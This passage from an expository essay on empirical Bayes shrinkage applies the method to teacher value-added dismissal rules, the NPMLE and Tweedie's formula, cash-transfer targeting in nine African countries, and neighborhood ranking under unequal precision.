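| Posterior tail probability | 4.2% | 5.8% | 0.392 | 38% |

With perfect information, the state would flag 5% of each half. Ranking on raw averages makes teachers with few pupils twice as likely to be flagged, because their averages are noisier and so more often extreme. Ranking on posterior means reverses the imbalance, because a teacher with eight pupils needs a much worse average to get a low estimate. All three rankings are far better than picking 5% at random, which would gain nothing on average and be wrong 95% of the time.

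The right ranking depends on the loss. Posterior means give the largest gain in test scores. A district that cares instead about flagging the right people should use the tail probability, as Gu and Koenker argue. Gu and Walters (2022), in *Empirical Bayes Methods*, derive the rule for a district that loses 1 when it flags a teacher whose true value is above a cutoff c and κ when it misses one below c. The district should flag a teacher when

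probability that θ is below c, given the signal ≥ 1/(1 + κ)

In the normal model, this means flagging a teacher when the posterior mean plus Φ⁻¹(1/(1 + κ)) times the posterior standard deviation is at most c, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The tail-probability ranking in the table flags everyone with at least a 31% chance of being in the bottom 5%, which suits a district that considers missing a teacher about 2.2 times as bad as wrongly flagging one. The two posterior rankings differ little here, and both improve on raw averages.

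Teachers may also respond to the rule. Gilraine and colleagues warn that posterior means give weak teachers a reason to seek smaller or fewer classes, because noisier estimates are shrunk more toward the average. In the example, a teacher with a true value of −0.5 has a 99% chance of being flagged with 60 pupils but only 46% with 8. Using raw averages weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, since the same teacher's chances are then 90% and 68%. Under both rules, equally skilled teachers face very different risks, so a rule that performs well on average can still be hard to defend to the teachers it affects.

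Gilraine and colleagues prefer to rank teachers on raw averages because this is more transparent and discourages gaming. Doing so makes little difference in their data, because the three ways of estimating value-added that they compare pick out nearly the same teachers. Only 34 of the 1,753 lowest-rated teachers in North Carolina, and 33 of 554 in Los Angeles, left the bottom 5% when the researchers replaced a normal prior with an unrestricted one. The gap in my example, between 8 and 60 pupils, is wider than most districts would have.

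### Robbins's compound decision problem

All of these posterior calculations treat teachers' true values as draws from a prior, even though a district employs a particular list of teachers who weren't sampled from a larger group. Walters (2024) raises the same puzzle about Boston's schools in *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics*, asking where the unsampled schools would be. He answers that the prior describes how true values actually vary, not anyone's beliefs.

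The statistician Herbert Robbins had made this precise in 1951 with what he called the compound decision problem. Someone faces n similar decisions and cares about the average loss over all of them. The true values θ₁ to θₙ are fixed. Consider only separable rules, which apply one function to each person's own signal, and let R(θ) be the risk of such a rule for a person whose true value is θ. With equal standard errors,

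average risk = [R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + … + R(θₙ)]/n

This equals the risk a Bayesian would calculate with a prior that puts probability 1/n on each true value. The best separable rule is therefore the Bayes rule whose prior is the actual distribution of true values. The argument does not require the true values to be random draws. When standard errors differ, using one prior for everyone also requires true values to be unrelated to precision.

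*Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (Ignatiadis and Kankanala, 2026) recounts Robbins's example, in which each true value is +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard error of 1. Suppose the task is to guess each sign, and a tenth of the values are +1. The plug-in rule guesses the sign of the signal and is wrong 15.9% of the time. The no-data rule guesses −1 for everyone and is wrong 10% of the time. The best separable rule guesses +1 when the signal exceeds ½ log((1 − p)/p), where p is the share of +1s. That threshold is 1.10 here, and the rule is wrong 7.0% of the time.

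The decision maker doesn't know p but can estimate it from the signals, because their average is close to 2p − 1. With 1,000 signals, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.016. Robbins's rule plugs this estimate into the formula. Rating teachers poses the same problem, except that the unknown is a whole distribution rather than a single share.

### Estimating a prior of any shape

In 1950, Robbins proposed dropping the assumption of a normal prior and choosing, from all possible distributions, the one that makes the observed signals most likely. This is the nonparametric maximum likelihood estimator, or NPMLE.

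Write φᵢ for the normal density with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ. If the prior is G, the density of person i's signal at x is

fᵢ(x) = ∫ φᵢ(x − θ) dG(θ)

which averages the noise curve over all the true values that could have produced x. The NPMLE is the G that maximizes

log f₁(X₁) + log f₂(X₂) + … + log fₙ(Xₙ)

Averaging two priors also averages the densities they give each signal, and the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The log-likelihood is therefore concave in the prior, so a search over all possible distributions cannot get stuck on a lower peak if it keeps climbing.

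1. Lay a fine grid of possible true values, t₁ to tₘ, across the range of the signals.
2. For each person i and grid point k, compute Lᵢₖ = φᵢ(Xᵢ − tₖ), the density of the person's signal if the true value were tₖ.
3. Find the weights wₖ, none negative and all adding to 1, that maximize the sum over people of log(Σₖ Lᵢₖwₖ).
4. Estimate each person's true value by the posterior mean, Σₖ tₖLᵢₖwₖ / Σₖ Lᵢₖwₖ.

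For decades, researchers did the third step slowly, by repeatedly replacing each weight with the average posterior probability of its grid point. In 2014 Roger Koenker and Ivan Mizera showed how to do it with modern convex optimization, which made the NPMLE practical for large administrative datasets. With the NPMLE, the analyst does not have to choose how smooth the prior should be.

The solution is always discrete, with at most as many points as there are people and usually far fewer. For example, if two signals have equal standard errors and each lies within one standard error of their midpoint, the NPMLE puts all its weight on the midpoint, and both people get the same estimate. If each lies 1.2 standard errors from the midpoint, the NPMLE has two equally weighted points, one on each side of the midpoint and 1.0 standard errors from it.

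These points are not types of teacher. Many different priors, smooth and discrete, produce almost the same distribution of noisy signals, so it is hard to tell from the data which prior is right. In *Normal approximations in nonparametric empirical Bayes*, Chen, Deb and Ignatiadis (2026) show that the NPMLE's distance from the true prior shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. They also note that intervals for individual true values built from the NPMLE tend to have poor coverage in practice, so a district should not use them to tell a teacher how certain a rating is.

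### Tweedie's formula

Posterior means are much easier to estimate than the prior. Differentiating fᵢ brings down a factor of −(x − θ)/σᵢ² inside the integral, and dividing by fᵢ turns the integral into a posterior average. Rearranging gives Tweedie's formula:

posterior mean at x = x + σᵢ² × fᵢ′(x)/fᵢ(x)

The formula uses only the density of the signals and its slope, not the prior. If the density is falling at x, lower signals nearby are more common than higher ones, so a signal of x is more likely to be an overestimate and the formula lowers it. With a normal prior, the correction is proportional to the signal's distance from the mean, which is linear shrinkage.

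Linear shrinkage can go badly wrong with other priors. Suppose σ = 1, and 90% of teachers have a true value of 0 and the other 10% have −3. The prior has a mean of −0.3 and a variance of 0.81, so linear shrinkage keeps 0.81/1.81, or 44.8%, of each signal's distance from −0.3.

| Signal | Linear shrinkage | Oracle Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| −1 | −0.61 | −0.07 |
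| −2 | −1.06 | −1.00 |
| −3 | −1.51 | −2.73 |
| −4 | −1.96 | −2.99 |

At a signal of −3, the density is 0.0439 and its slope is 0.0120. Tweedie's formula adds 0.0120/0.0439 = 0.27, giving an estimate of −2.73. Linear shrinkage adds 1.49, so the weakest teachers look only half as weak as they are. It also makes ordinary teachers with a signal of −1 look considerably worse than average. The risk of linear shrinkage is 0.448, compared with 1 for the plug-in rule, 0.81 for guessing the mean without data, and 0.229 for the oracle Bayes rule. Linear shrinkage is therefore a large improvement on the raw signal, as the James-Stein theorem would suggest, but it has nearly twice the risk of the oracle Bayes rule, which uses the same signals.

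### How close the NPMLE comes to the oracle

Estimating the prior adds error, which Gilraine and colleagues measured with simulated data on 10,000 teachers with 16 pupils each, averaging over 500 repetitions. One of their priors is normal. Another has the same mean and variance but clusters 2.5% of teachers around −1 and 2.5% around +1.

| Rule | Total squared error, normal prior | Total squared error, clustered prior |
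|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 156.1 | 156.1 |
| Normal-prior shrinkage | 130.5 | 130.5 |
| NPMLE | 131.1 | 107.5 |
| Oracle Bayes | 130.5 | 106.8 |

When the prior is normal, the NPMLE performs about 0.4% worse. When it is not, the NPMLE cuts the error of normal-prior shrinkage by 18% and has a regret of less than 1% against the oracle Bayes rule. In simulations, the NPMLE came close to the oracle with about 1,000 teachers.

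Theory explains why the gap closes so fast. Wenhua Jiang and Cun-Hui Zhang proved in 2009 that, with equal standard errors and bounded true values,

(√MSE of the NPMLE rule − √MSE of the oracle Bayes rule)² ≤ C(log n)⁵/n

where MSE is the mean squared error per person and C is a constant that does not depend on n. Jiang extended the theory to unequal standard errors in 2020. Soloff, Guntuboyina and Sen (2025) extended it further, to people who each have several true values. This later work bounds the gap in mean squared error itself:

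MSE of the NPMLE rule − MSE of the oracle Bayes rule ≤ C(log n)^q/n

for some fixed power q. In words, the regret against the oracle Bayes rule falls almost in proportion to the number of people. Estimating just the mean and variance of a normal prior gives a regret of order 1/n, so estimating an entire distribution costs only the extra logarithms.

The bounds describe how fast the error shrinks as the number of teachers grows, but they are not useful as guarantees for a particular district. With 1,000 teachers, (log n)⁵/n is about 16, far larger than any plausible error. The simulations are a better guide to the error at actual sample sizes.

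The NPMLE rule comes close to the oracle, but Ignatiadis and Kankanala prove that it is inadmissible when standard errors are equal, meaning that some other rule never has higher risk and sometimes has lower risk. They study a fully Bayesian alternative that averages over many plausible priors instead of treating a single estimated prior as exact. This alternative is admissible and has a similar guarantee of near-optimal risk. The difference matters most in small samples, such as a study of 75 nurse practitioners, where the estimated prior is very uncertain.

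### North Carolina and Los Angeles

Gilraine and colleagues applied both priors to about 35,000 teachers in North Carolina and 11,000 in the Los Angeles Unified School District, all teaching grades three to five. North Carolina's estimated distribution is close to normal, with somewhat more teachers near the average. The Los Angeles distribution is lopsided, with far fewer very weak teachers than a normal distribution with the same variance.

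They first tested the estimates by predicting each teacher's results the following year. The errors below exclude the noise expected from the size of that year's class.

| Rule | North Carolina, 1 prior year | North Carolina, 3 prior years | Los Angeles, 1 prior year | Los Angeles, 3 prior years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.0486 | 0.0283 | 0.0714 | 0.0523 |
| Normal-prior shrinkage | 0.0378 | 0.0265 | 0.0630 | 0.0512 |
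| NPMLE | 0.0378 | 0.0261 | 0.0631 | 0.0510 |

Most of the benefit comes from shrinking the estimates at all, especially with a single year of data. The NPMLE improves on normal-prior shrinkage by at most 1.5% in these columns, and in Los Angeles it does very slightly worse with one year of data. Hull and Kolesár reach a similar conclusion about schools in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, where nonparametric methods add little once the analyst accounts for the link between middle schools' value-added and the precision of their estimates.

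The shape of the prior matters much more for forecasting what the dismissal policy would achieve. Gilraine and colleagues simulated a district that has 20 pupils in each class and, after three years, replaces the 5% of teachers with the lowest raw averages.

| Forecast | North Carolina, normal prior | North Carolina, NPMLE | Los Angeles, normal prior | Los Angeles, NPMLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score gain in affected classes | 0.437 | 0.407 | 0.638 | 0.507 |
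| Dismissed teachers not truly in the bottom 5% | 23.5% | 22.2% | 17.0% | 21.4% |

In Los Angeles, the normal prior overstates the gain from replacing low-scoring teachers by 26% and understates the share of wrongful dismissals by about a fifth. It implies many more very weak teachers than the district has. The actual low scorers are closer to one another and to the teachers just above the cutoff, so replacing them gains less and identifying them is harder. Averaged over all pupils in the district, the gain is 0.025 standard deviations, compared with 0.032 under the normal prior.

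These are forecasts from a model, since neither school system carried out the policy. The forecast gain is the more trustworthy of the two, because it depends mainly on the distribution of signals. When standard errors are equal, Tweedie's formula implies that

average true value of those below a cutoff = their average signal + σ² × f(cutoff)/(share below the cutoff)

Everything on the right is easy to estimate with thousands of teachers. The share of wrongful dismissals is much harder to estimate because it also depends on where the true bottom 5% begins, which is a feature of the prior itself.

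The assumption that pupils' errors are independent matters almost as much as the shape of the prior. The basic model makes this assumption, but a dog barking outside on test day can lower the scores of a whole class, and the model counts the drop as part of the teacher's effect. When Gilraine and colleagues allowed for such shocks, the forecast gain in Los Angeles fell from 0.507 to 0.40. The normal prior then gave a gain of 0.46, which was still too high, but by less than before.

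The normal prior can err in either direction. *A New Method for Estimating Teacher Value-Added*, an earlier version of the study by Gilraine, Gu and McMillan, found that it could substantially understate the gains from policies to retain teachers. The problem would also grow if a district dismissed its lowest-rated teachers every year. Each round would remove more of the lower tail, but a normal prior would still assume one and so overstate the gain from the next round.

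### When the noise is not normal

The NPMLE, as described so far, assumes normal noise with a known standard error. Analysts usually defend this by pointing out that each signal averages many measurements, and that averages tend toward a normal distribution. Chen and colleagues work out how much the approximation costs. If each signal averages independent measurements with well-behaved tails, then

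(√MSE of the NPMLE rule − √MSE of the oracle Bayes rule)² ≤ C(log n)⁵(1/n + 1/J)

The oracle here receives exactly normal signals. J is the harmonic mean of the number of measurements per person, so small groups lower it sharply. If half the teachers have 8 pupils and half have 60, the ordinary average is 34 but J is only 14. The penalty falls to roughly 1/J² when the noise is symmetric and its standard error is known.

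In simulations based on a study of hiring discrimination at 108 large American firms, where J is about 87, halving or doubling J barely changed the regret, while adding firms reduced it substantially. With only 108 firms, the NPMLE did worse than simpler methods, so the shortage of firms was a bigger problem than the shape of the noise.

Wage data from the Veneto region of Italy are a harder test. Economists use workers who change employers to estimate how much each firm pays above or below the norm, and the average firm in these data has only 2.67 such workers. The estimates also depend on one another, because each move involves two firms. By Chen and colleagues' measures, the 73,928 firms provide about as much information as 4,100 independent ones, with an effective J of 2.5.

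For the test on real wages, they chose 21,565 better-connected firms, with an effective J of 5.9. They estimated the firms' pay premiums from some of the workers who moved and used those estimates to predict the wage changes of other movers. They fitted both priors separately within five groups of firms with similar standard errors. The last column gives the slope from regressing actual wage changes on predicted ones.

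| Method | Mean squared error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.0774 | 0.57 |
| Normal-prior shrinkage | 0.0672 | 0.81 |
| NPMLE | 0.0670 | 0.80 |
| Joint shrinkage of worker and firm effects | 0.0651 | 0.85 |

The NPMLE reduces the plug-in error by 13.4%, and normal-prior shrinkage reduces it by 13.1%, which is practically a tie. Part of every error is variation in wages that no estimate of a firm's premium could predict, so these percentages understate how much the premium estimates improved. Both sets of predictions are still too spread out, as their slopes of about 0.8 show.

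In simulations modeled on the full set of firms, normal-prior shrinkage did slightly better than the NPMLE, but doubling the effective J reversed the order. On the real wages, the largest improvement over normal-prior shrinkage came from a method that uses the pattern of which workers moved between which firms, information that neither prior includes.

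## Cash transfers in nine African countries: the rules compared

A government that knew every household's consumption could spend a small antipoverty budget well by raising the poorest households to a common level until the money ran out. The plug-in rule does the same with predicted consumption, and empirical Bayes does it with posterior means. Yamin compared the results in September 2026 using household surveys from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana, Malawi, Mali, Niger, Nigeria, Tanzania and Uganda. These surveys record each household's actual consumption, so they show who needed the money.

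### The simulation

For each country, the simulation repeats these steps 500 times.

1. Draw 500 households from the survey and train a model to predict consumption from observable traits.
2. Predict consumption for the remaining households, which number from 2,178 in Uganda to 9,897 in Burkina Faso.
3. Divide the budget among the remaining households using each rule.
4. Score the payments against the households' recorded consumption.

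About 40% of people in each country are below the poverty line, z. The budget is 0.5% of the poverty line per person, enough to close between 3.3% and 5.2% of the total shortfall. This budget is small but realistic. Yamin calculated 11 budgets from real programs and plans in five of these countries, and 10 of them were smaller.

The plug-in rule appears twice, once with predictions from ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard linear regression, and once with predictions from XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Empirical Bayes uses the OLS predictions and their standard errors, and estimates the prior with the NPMLE.

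A household that consumes y and receives t has a loss of (z − y − t)². A rule's gain is how much it reduces total loss compared with paying nobody, as a percentage of the reduction possible with perfect information.

| Average over nine countries | Plug-in OLS | Plug-in XGBoost | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 14.6 | 20.7 | 24.5 |
| Poor people reached | 7.0% | 11.0% | 12.3% |
| Recipients who were not poor | 21.4% | 24.5% | 22.7% |
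| Average payment, as a share of the poverty line | 15.2% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| Budget that closed poverty gaps | 70.1% | 70.4% | 71.8% |
| Overshoot: money that lifted poor recipients past the line | 10.6% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Leakage: money paid to people who were not poor | 19.3% | 21.8% | 19.2% |
| Unspent | 0.0% | 3.0% | 4.3% |

Empirical Bayes has the highest average gain, but it is about 75 points below the gain with perfect information. It is no better than the plug-in OLS rule at avoiding payments to people who are not poor, and it puts only slightly more of the budget toward closing poverty gaps. The two rules differ mainly in the size of their payments. The plug-in OLS rule gives large sums to the few households with the lowest predictions, many of which are low partly by chance, while empirical Bayes gives smaller sums to nearly twice as many people.

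The loss function rewards this. Write g for a household's true gap, z − y, which is negative for a household above the line. Paying it t changes its loss by t² − 2tg. Adding this up over all payments gives

reduction in loss per unit of money = 2 × average gap − average payment

where both averages count each unit of money once, so that larger payments weigh more. A rule can thus lose by paying people with small or negative gaps, and also by making its payments too large. With a poverty line of 100, paying 15 to a household that consumes 70 lowers the loss by 675. Paying the same 15 to a household that consumes 130 raises it by 1,125, which more than cancels the first payment.

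XGBoost's advantage over OLS also seems to come from smaller payments, because it does not predict consumption any better. Averaged over the nine countries, OLS explains 39.2% of the variance in consumption and XGBoost explains 38.8%. But XGBoost's predictions are less extreme. They fall below the poverty line for 21% of people, compared with 27% for OLS, and XGBoost's average payment is almost the same as that of empirical Bayes.

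### Ethiopia and Nigeria

The results behind the averages differ greatly from country to country. The table also shows three measures that might explain the differences: the share of variance that OLS explains (R²), the share of poor people whom OLS correctly predicts to be poor, and the share of all people whose consumption is within 10% of the poverty line.

| Country | R² | Poor people identified | People near the line | Gain, plug-in OLS | Gain, plug-in XGBoost | Gain, empirical Bayes |
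|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.48 | 61% | 11.0% | 50.0 | 52.9 | 58.7 |
| Uganda | 0.41 | 53% | 13.0% | 36.0 | 35.8 | 40.7 |
| Ghana | 0.39 | 50% | 9.4% | 22.9 | 42.3 | 39.0 |
| Malawi | 0.40 | 40% | 12.9% | 19.2 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Burkina Faso | 0.50 | 51% | 16.7% | 13.4 | 14.7 | 24.4 |
| Tanzania | 0.45 | 51% | 12.5% | 13.2 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| Niger | 0.41 | 51% | 16.2% | 10.2 | 11.6 | 15.8 |
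| Mali | 0.37 | 33% | 10.0% | −12.2 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Ethiopia | 0.12 | 27% | 13.3% | −21.3 | −7.0 | −6.8 |

In Ethiopia, all three rules do worse than paying nobody. The predictions explain only 12% of the variance, and a household with a very low prediction is often not poor. Under the plug-in OLS rule, 36% of recipients are above the poverty line, and they receive a third of the money. In Nigeria, where the same kind of model explains 48% of the variance, only 7% of recipients are above the line, and they receive 5.5% of the money.

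Shrinkage limits the damage in Ethiopia, but the empirical Bayes rule still scores below zero, which is worse than paying nobody. Few households still appear to be poor after shrinkage, so the rule leaves 32.5% of the budget unspent. The negative score also shows that something is wrong with the rule's assumptions or its estimated prior, because the oracle Bayes rule would pay nobody whenever that was better and so cannot do worse on average than paying nobody. For the score to be negative, the recipients' true gaps must have averaged less than half of what they were paid. The empirical Bayes rule never pays a household more than its estimated gap, so even the shrunken predictions made these households look much poorer than they were.

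The plug-in rule can gain little even with good predictions when many people are near the poverty line. OLS fits best in Burkina Faso, yet the plug-in gain there is only 13.4. Just 2.6% of people there consume less than half the poverty line, compared with 12.6% in Ghana. For a household that consumes 95 when the line is 100, any payment above 10 does more harm than good under this loss. Payments in Burkina Faso average 14 under plug-in OLS and 8.3 under empirical Bayes, which nearly doubles the gain.

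Tanzania and Uganda look alike on all three measures, but the plug-in OLS gain is 13.2 in Tanzania and 36.0 in Uganda, so the measures do not fully explain the gains. With such a small budget, the result depends on the few households with the lowest predictions. A quarter of the people paid in Tanzania are not poor, compared with a tenth in Uganda, and a measure of fit across the whole population can miss this difference.

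### Is it harmful to pay someone above the line?

All of the negative scores depend on a loss that treats lifting people above the poverty line as harmful. Yamin defends this choice by arguing that money paid to better-off households is no longer available for poorer ones. That is true, but a fixed budget already accounts for it. The squared loss adds a further penalty that grows with the recipient's consumption, so paying 10 to a household at 200 counts as much worse than paying 10 to a household at 110, even though both payments waste the same amount.

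Yamin also scores the same payments with a one-sided loss, which is the squared shortfall for people who are still poor after the transfer and zero for everyone else. Under this loss, a transfer can be wasted but cannot do worse than no transfer, so every rule scores at least zero. The average gains are 36.3 for plug-in OLS, 38.9 for plug-in XGBoost and 40.4 for empirical Bayes. The rules rank in the same order as before, but the lead of empirical Bayes over plug-in OLS shrinks from 9.9 points to about 4.

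In Ethiopia the order reverses. Plug-in OLS scores 26.9, XGBoost 25.1 and empirical Bayes 18.7, because the money that empirical Bayes left unspent would have helped some poor people. The empirical Bayes rule was optimized for one loss and scored with another. When Yamin reoptimizes it for the one-sided loss, it spends the whole budget and scores 27.7, slightly ahead of plug-in OLS. Across the nine countries, reoptimizing raises the average only from 40.4 to 41.5, so the choice of loss matters most where the predictions are poor. The reoptimized rule needs each household's whole posterior distribution, which is harder to estimate than the posterior mean.

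The plug-in OLS rule does better on some other goals. It lifts more people across the poverty line than empirical Bayes because it makes larger payments, although the ranking changes at a lower consumption cutoff. A government that wants to report the largest fall in the poverty rate could therefore reasonably prefer the plug-in rule. The rule also closes slightly more of the total gap among people who consume less than half the poverty line, 3.0% compared with 2.8% for empirical Bayes and 2.6% for XGBoost. It reaches only 12.1% of these people, while empirical Bayes reaches 19.6%, but its payments are much larger.

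Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, whom Yamin cites, argued in 2022 that targeting transfers by deprivation alone usually fails to maximize social welfare, even for a government that gives priority to redistribution. The worst-off households may not benefit most from a transfer. Shrinking the consumption predictions cannot settle whether to target deprivation or impact, because a program aimed at impact would need predictions of how much each household would benefit.

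### What the gain is worth in money

A gain of 10 points is hard to interpret, so Yamin also calculates how much less a government could spend with empirical Bayes while closing the same total poverty gap. Compared with the plug-in OLS rule, the saving averages 6.7% and ranges from 1.9% in Tanzania to 12.7% in Mali. Compared with plug-in XGBoost, it averages 3.4%, but the government would need to spend 2.6% more with empirical Bayes in Ghana and 2.7% more in Ethiopia.

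Tanzania's cash transfer program had reached 1.1 million households by the end of 2015, at an estimated cost of $139 million a year. A 1.9% saving would be about $2.6 million a year. This figure is rough because the 1.9% comes from a simulation whose budget per person was about half the program's. Achieving the saving would require only some extra computation.

Collecting more data also helps, and can be compared directly with shrinkage:

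| Households in the training survey | Plug-in OLS | Plug-in XGBoost | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −0.3 | 14.8 | 17.9 |
| 500 | 14.6 | 20.6 | 24.4 |
| 1,000 | 22.2 | 25.6 | 28.5 |

With a survey of 250 households, the plug-in OLS rule does no better on average than paying nobody. Empirical Bayes with 500 households does better than plug-in OLS with 1,000, so at 500 households, adding shrinkage to OLS improves the results more than doubling the survey. The advantage of empirical Bayes over plug-in OLS falls from 18.2 points with 250 households to 6.3 with 1,000, because a larger survey leaves less noise to correct.

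Gains fall for every rule as the budget rises. At a quarter of the main budget, the three rules score 18.9, 24.0 and 28.6, and at four times the main budget they score 5.1, 13.4 and 16.5. Empirical Bayes scores highest at 10 of the 11 budgets based on actual programs and plans. Its biggest lead is in a 2,281-household pilot in Niger, where it scores 33.9, compared with 23.6 for XGBoost and 8.6 for plug-in OLS. For the planned program in Mali, only plug-in OLS does worse than paying nobody, scoring −12.2.

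The exception is Malawi's 2013 program, which had a budget of less than 0.07% of the poverty line per person. There the plug-in OLS rule scores 29.9, empirical Bayes 28.1 and XGBoost 21.9. At the larger budget Malawi planned for 2015, empirical Bayes leads with 22.8, and plug-in OLS scores 19.8.

The type of shrinkage matters much more here than it did for teachers, where a normal prior captured nearly all the benefit. A version of James-Stein shrinkage adapted to unequal standard errors raises the plug-in OLS gain by only 1.6 points, to 16.1, still below XGBoost's gain. The NPMLE raises it by about 10 points, to 24.5. Yamin restricts the range of true values that the estimated prior can cover, and without that restriction the gain is 23.4.

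The NPMLE rule also assumes no precision dependence. Yamin doubts this, because traits associated with higher incomes, such as a tile roof, are rare in poor countries, so predictions for the households that have them are less precise. But CLOSE-NPMLE, which allows for precision dependence, gains only 21.3, so allowing for it does not help on average here, though it can matter a great deal in other applications.

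### Why not shrink the XGBoost predictions?

XGBoost does better than OLS under the plug-in rule, but Yamin applies empirical Bayes only to OLS because the method requires signals that are approximately unbiased and normal, with known standard errors. An OLS prediction roughly meets these conditions when the linear model is adequate, and a standard formula gives its standard error. XGBoost is designed to reduce noise by allowing some bias, and its predictions do not come with a comparable standard error.

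XGBoost already shrinks its predictions, so empirical Bayes would shrink them a second time if an analyst treated them as unbiased. The bias also differs from household to household, depending on how the trees group them, so a single correction cannot undo it. When Yamin fixes XGBoost's settings in advance instead of tuning them separately for each training sample, its gain falls from about 21 to 13.4, below that of the plug-in OLS rule.

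Ignatiadis and Wager could combine XGBoost with empirical Bayes to estimate crime rates because they had a separate noisy measurement of each community's crime rate to shrink toward the prediction. A government using a proxy means test usually cannot do this because it has no measurement of a household's consumption apart from the prediction.

### How close empirical Bayes comes to the oracle

The 2026 simulation cannot include the oracle Bayes rule because the true prior in the real surveys is unknown. A 2025 version of Yamin's paper includes it in an idealized simulation for the same nine countries. For that simulation, Yamin used XGBoost to estimate the average consumption of households with given traits, treated the estimates as the true values and added artificial normal noise with known standard errors. The poverty line was median consumption, and the budget was a tenth of the amount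 needed to end poverty.

In the main comparison, the noise variance was four times the variance of true consumption. Empirical Bayes achieved between 15% and 30% of the reduction in loss possible with perfect information, and came very close to the oracle. In Burkina Faso, both rules paid 22% of the population, with average payments of 1.30 under empirical Bayes and 1.27 under the oracle, in the survey's units. The plug-in rule paid only 2% there, with an average payment of 11.58. In every country, it missed 96% or 97% of poor households, compared with 70% to 74% for empirical Bayes. It also did worse than making no transfers in all nine countries, while James-Stein shrinkage helped modestly in each.

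The small regret against the oracle shows that estimating the prior worsens decisions only slightly when all the assumptions hold, and that most of the remaining shortfall from perfect information is unavoidable with these predictions. The result provides little evidence about cases such as Ethiopia, where the assumptions appear to fail.

This earlier simulation also tested an equal payment to every household, which the 2026 simulation does not. Equal payments and no transfers are both no-data rules, but they have different effects. An equal payment of b changes the average squared loss by

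b² − 2b(z − average consumption)

which is an increase whenever average consumption is above the poverty line. It normally is when the line is the median, because a few well-off households pull up the average. Equal payments therefore do worse than no transfers under the squared loss, even though they reach every poor household. Under the one-sided loss they would do better than no transfers. How they would compare with the three rules in the 2026 simulation is unknown.

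The 2025 paper also reports a more realistic test using records of about 3.9 million Mexican households. Yamin drew 500 survey samples, trained the models on each one, and set the poverty line at the 25th percentile of income. The budget equaled the poverty gap, so perfect information would have eliminated poverty. On the scale used above, plug-in OLS scored −55.8, plug-in XGBoost −55.3 and empirical Bayes −52.8, so under the squared loss all three did far worse than paying nobody. Empirical Bayes beat plug-in OLS in 499 of the 500 samples and plug-in XGBoost in 74.2% of them, but it closed only 2% of the shortfall between plug-in OLS and perfect information.

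As in Ethiopia, the negative score suggests that the rule's assumptions fail, probably because the predictions have systematic errors as well as random ones. If a linear model consistently underestimates the income of certain kinds of household, every survey sample will produce nearly the same mistake, and a correction for sampling noise will remove little of it.

### Poor households that predictions miss

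Proxy means tests miss many poor people even before a budget limits who gets paid. Yamin cites 2018 work by Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, who gathered the nine-country data. When they used the method to find the poorest 20% of people in several African countries, about 40% of the people it selected were not in that group, and it missed about 70% of the people who were. These rates imply that the method selected only about 10% of the population, as expected when predictions vary less than actual consumption.

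Studies that Yamin cites have generally found that more complex models don't improve accuracy much when they use the same survey data. New kinds of data can help more. *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (Pritadrajati, 2026) describes an emergency program in Togo that used satellite images to find poor areas and phone records to find poor people within them. In rural areas, the program identified 47% of the poor, compared with 33% when the government chose by area alone. But in Bangladesh, a 2025 study by Emily Aiken and four co-authors found that phone data identified 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test identified 52%. Phone data are cheaper to collect, so they may still be the better choice for screening a very large population.

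Pritadrajati objects that such figures can overlook people who are missing from the data. The Togolese program required a phone and a SIM card, so the 15% of people who lived in households without a phone risked being excluded. People who farm seasonally or sell food from home also leave few records. A model can become more accurate on average and still miss the same households, and shrinkage cannot help a household that has no prediction. The nine-country simulation can also overlook such households, because every household in it answered a detailed survey.

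Under empirical Bayes, a household that looks very poor but has a rare combination of traits will generally receive less than a household with the same prediction and more common traits, because unusual traits make predictions noisier. This can happen even when the data on the household are good.

### How households respond

The simulation also holds each household's behavior fixed, but real households may change theirs in response to the eligibility rules. Pritadrajati studied unconditional cash transfers that Indonesia introduced in 2005, 2008 and 2013. In the first year after the later programs, employment fell by about 2% and formal employment by about 8%, each relative to its average. Recipients became less likely to enter formal jobs, but not significantly more likely to leave them.

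The payments did not fall as earnings rose, so recipients had no immediate reason to avoid formal work. Pritadrajati suggests that they feared losing future aid, because the later programs ranked households partly by employment status and occupation. Formal employment also fell in Uruguay, where eligibility depended explicitly on registered earnings. But a review of seven randomized evaluations in six countries found no systematic evidence that cash transfers discourage work, and the Indonesian effects were small and short-lived.

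More complicated prediction models could make this problem better or worse. Households that cannot tell which traits count may stop trying to adjust them, or may avoid any visible improvement in their lives for fear of losing aid. Machine learning could also make it easier to reassess eligibility often, which would give households more reason to worry about how a new job would affect their payments. Pritadrajati notes that little is known about how people respond to eligibility decisions made by algorithms.

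## Choosing neighborhoods when precision and quality are linked

Creating Moves to Opportunity, a program in Seattle, helped low-income families with housing vouchers move to neighborhoods where children from poor families had tended to earn more as adults. Its organizers ranked census tracts (areas of a few thousand people) by shrunken estimates of those children's later incomes and recommended the top third. Choosing a fixed number of top-ranked options is the safest use of the plug-in rule when every signal is equally noisy. But when some tracts have much noisier estimates than others, the rule can do worse than choosing tracts at random.

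Suppose a city has 200 tracts and wants to recommend 20. A hundred tracts have a true value of 1 and almost no measurement error. The other hundred have a true value of 0 and a standard error of 5. About 42 of these noisy tracts will have estimates above 1, so the 20 tracts with the highest estimates will essentially all be noisy. Their estimates average about 7, but their true values average 0. Choosing 20 tracts at random would give an average true value of 0.5.

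Shrinking every estimate toward one common mean corrects the ranking here, but not the estimates themselves. The true values have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so a noisy tract's estimate keeps only 0.25/25.25, or about 1%, of its distance from the mean and ends up near 0.5. The top 20 now come from the precise group, but the noisy tracts' estimates are still about half as high as the precise ones', even though their true value is zero. If the city could recommend any number of tracts at a cost of 0.3 each, it would accept nearly all of the noisy ones and lose 0.3 on each.

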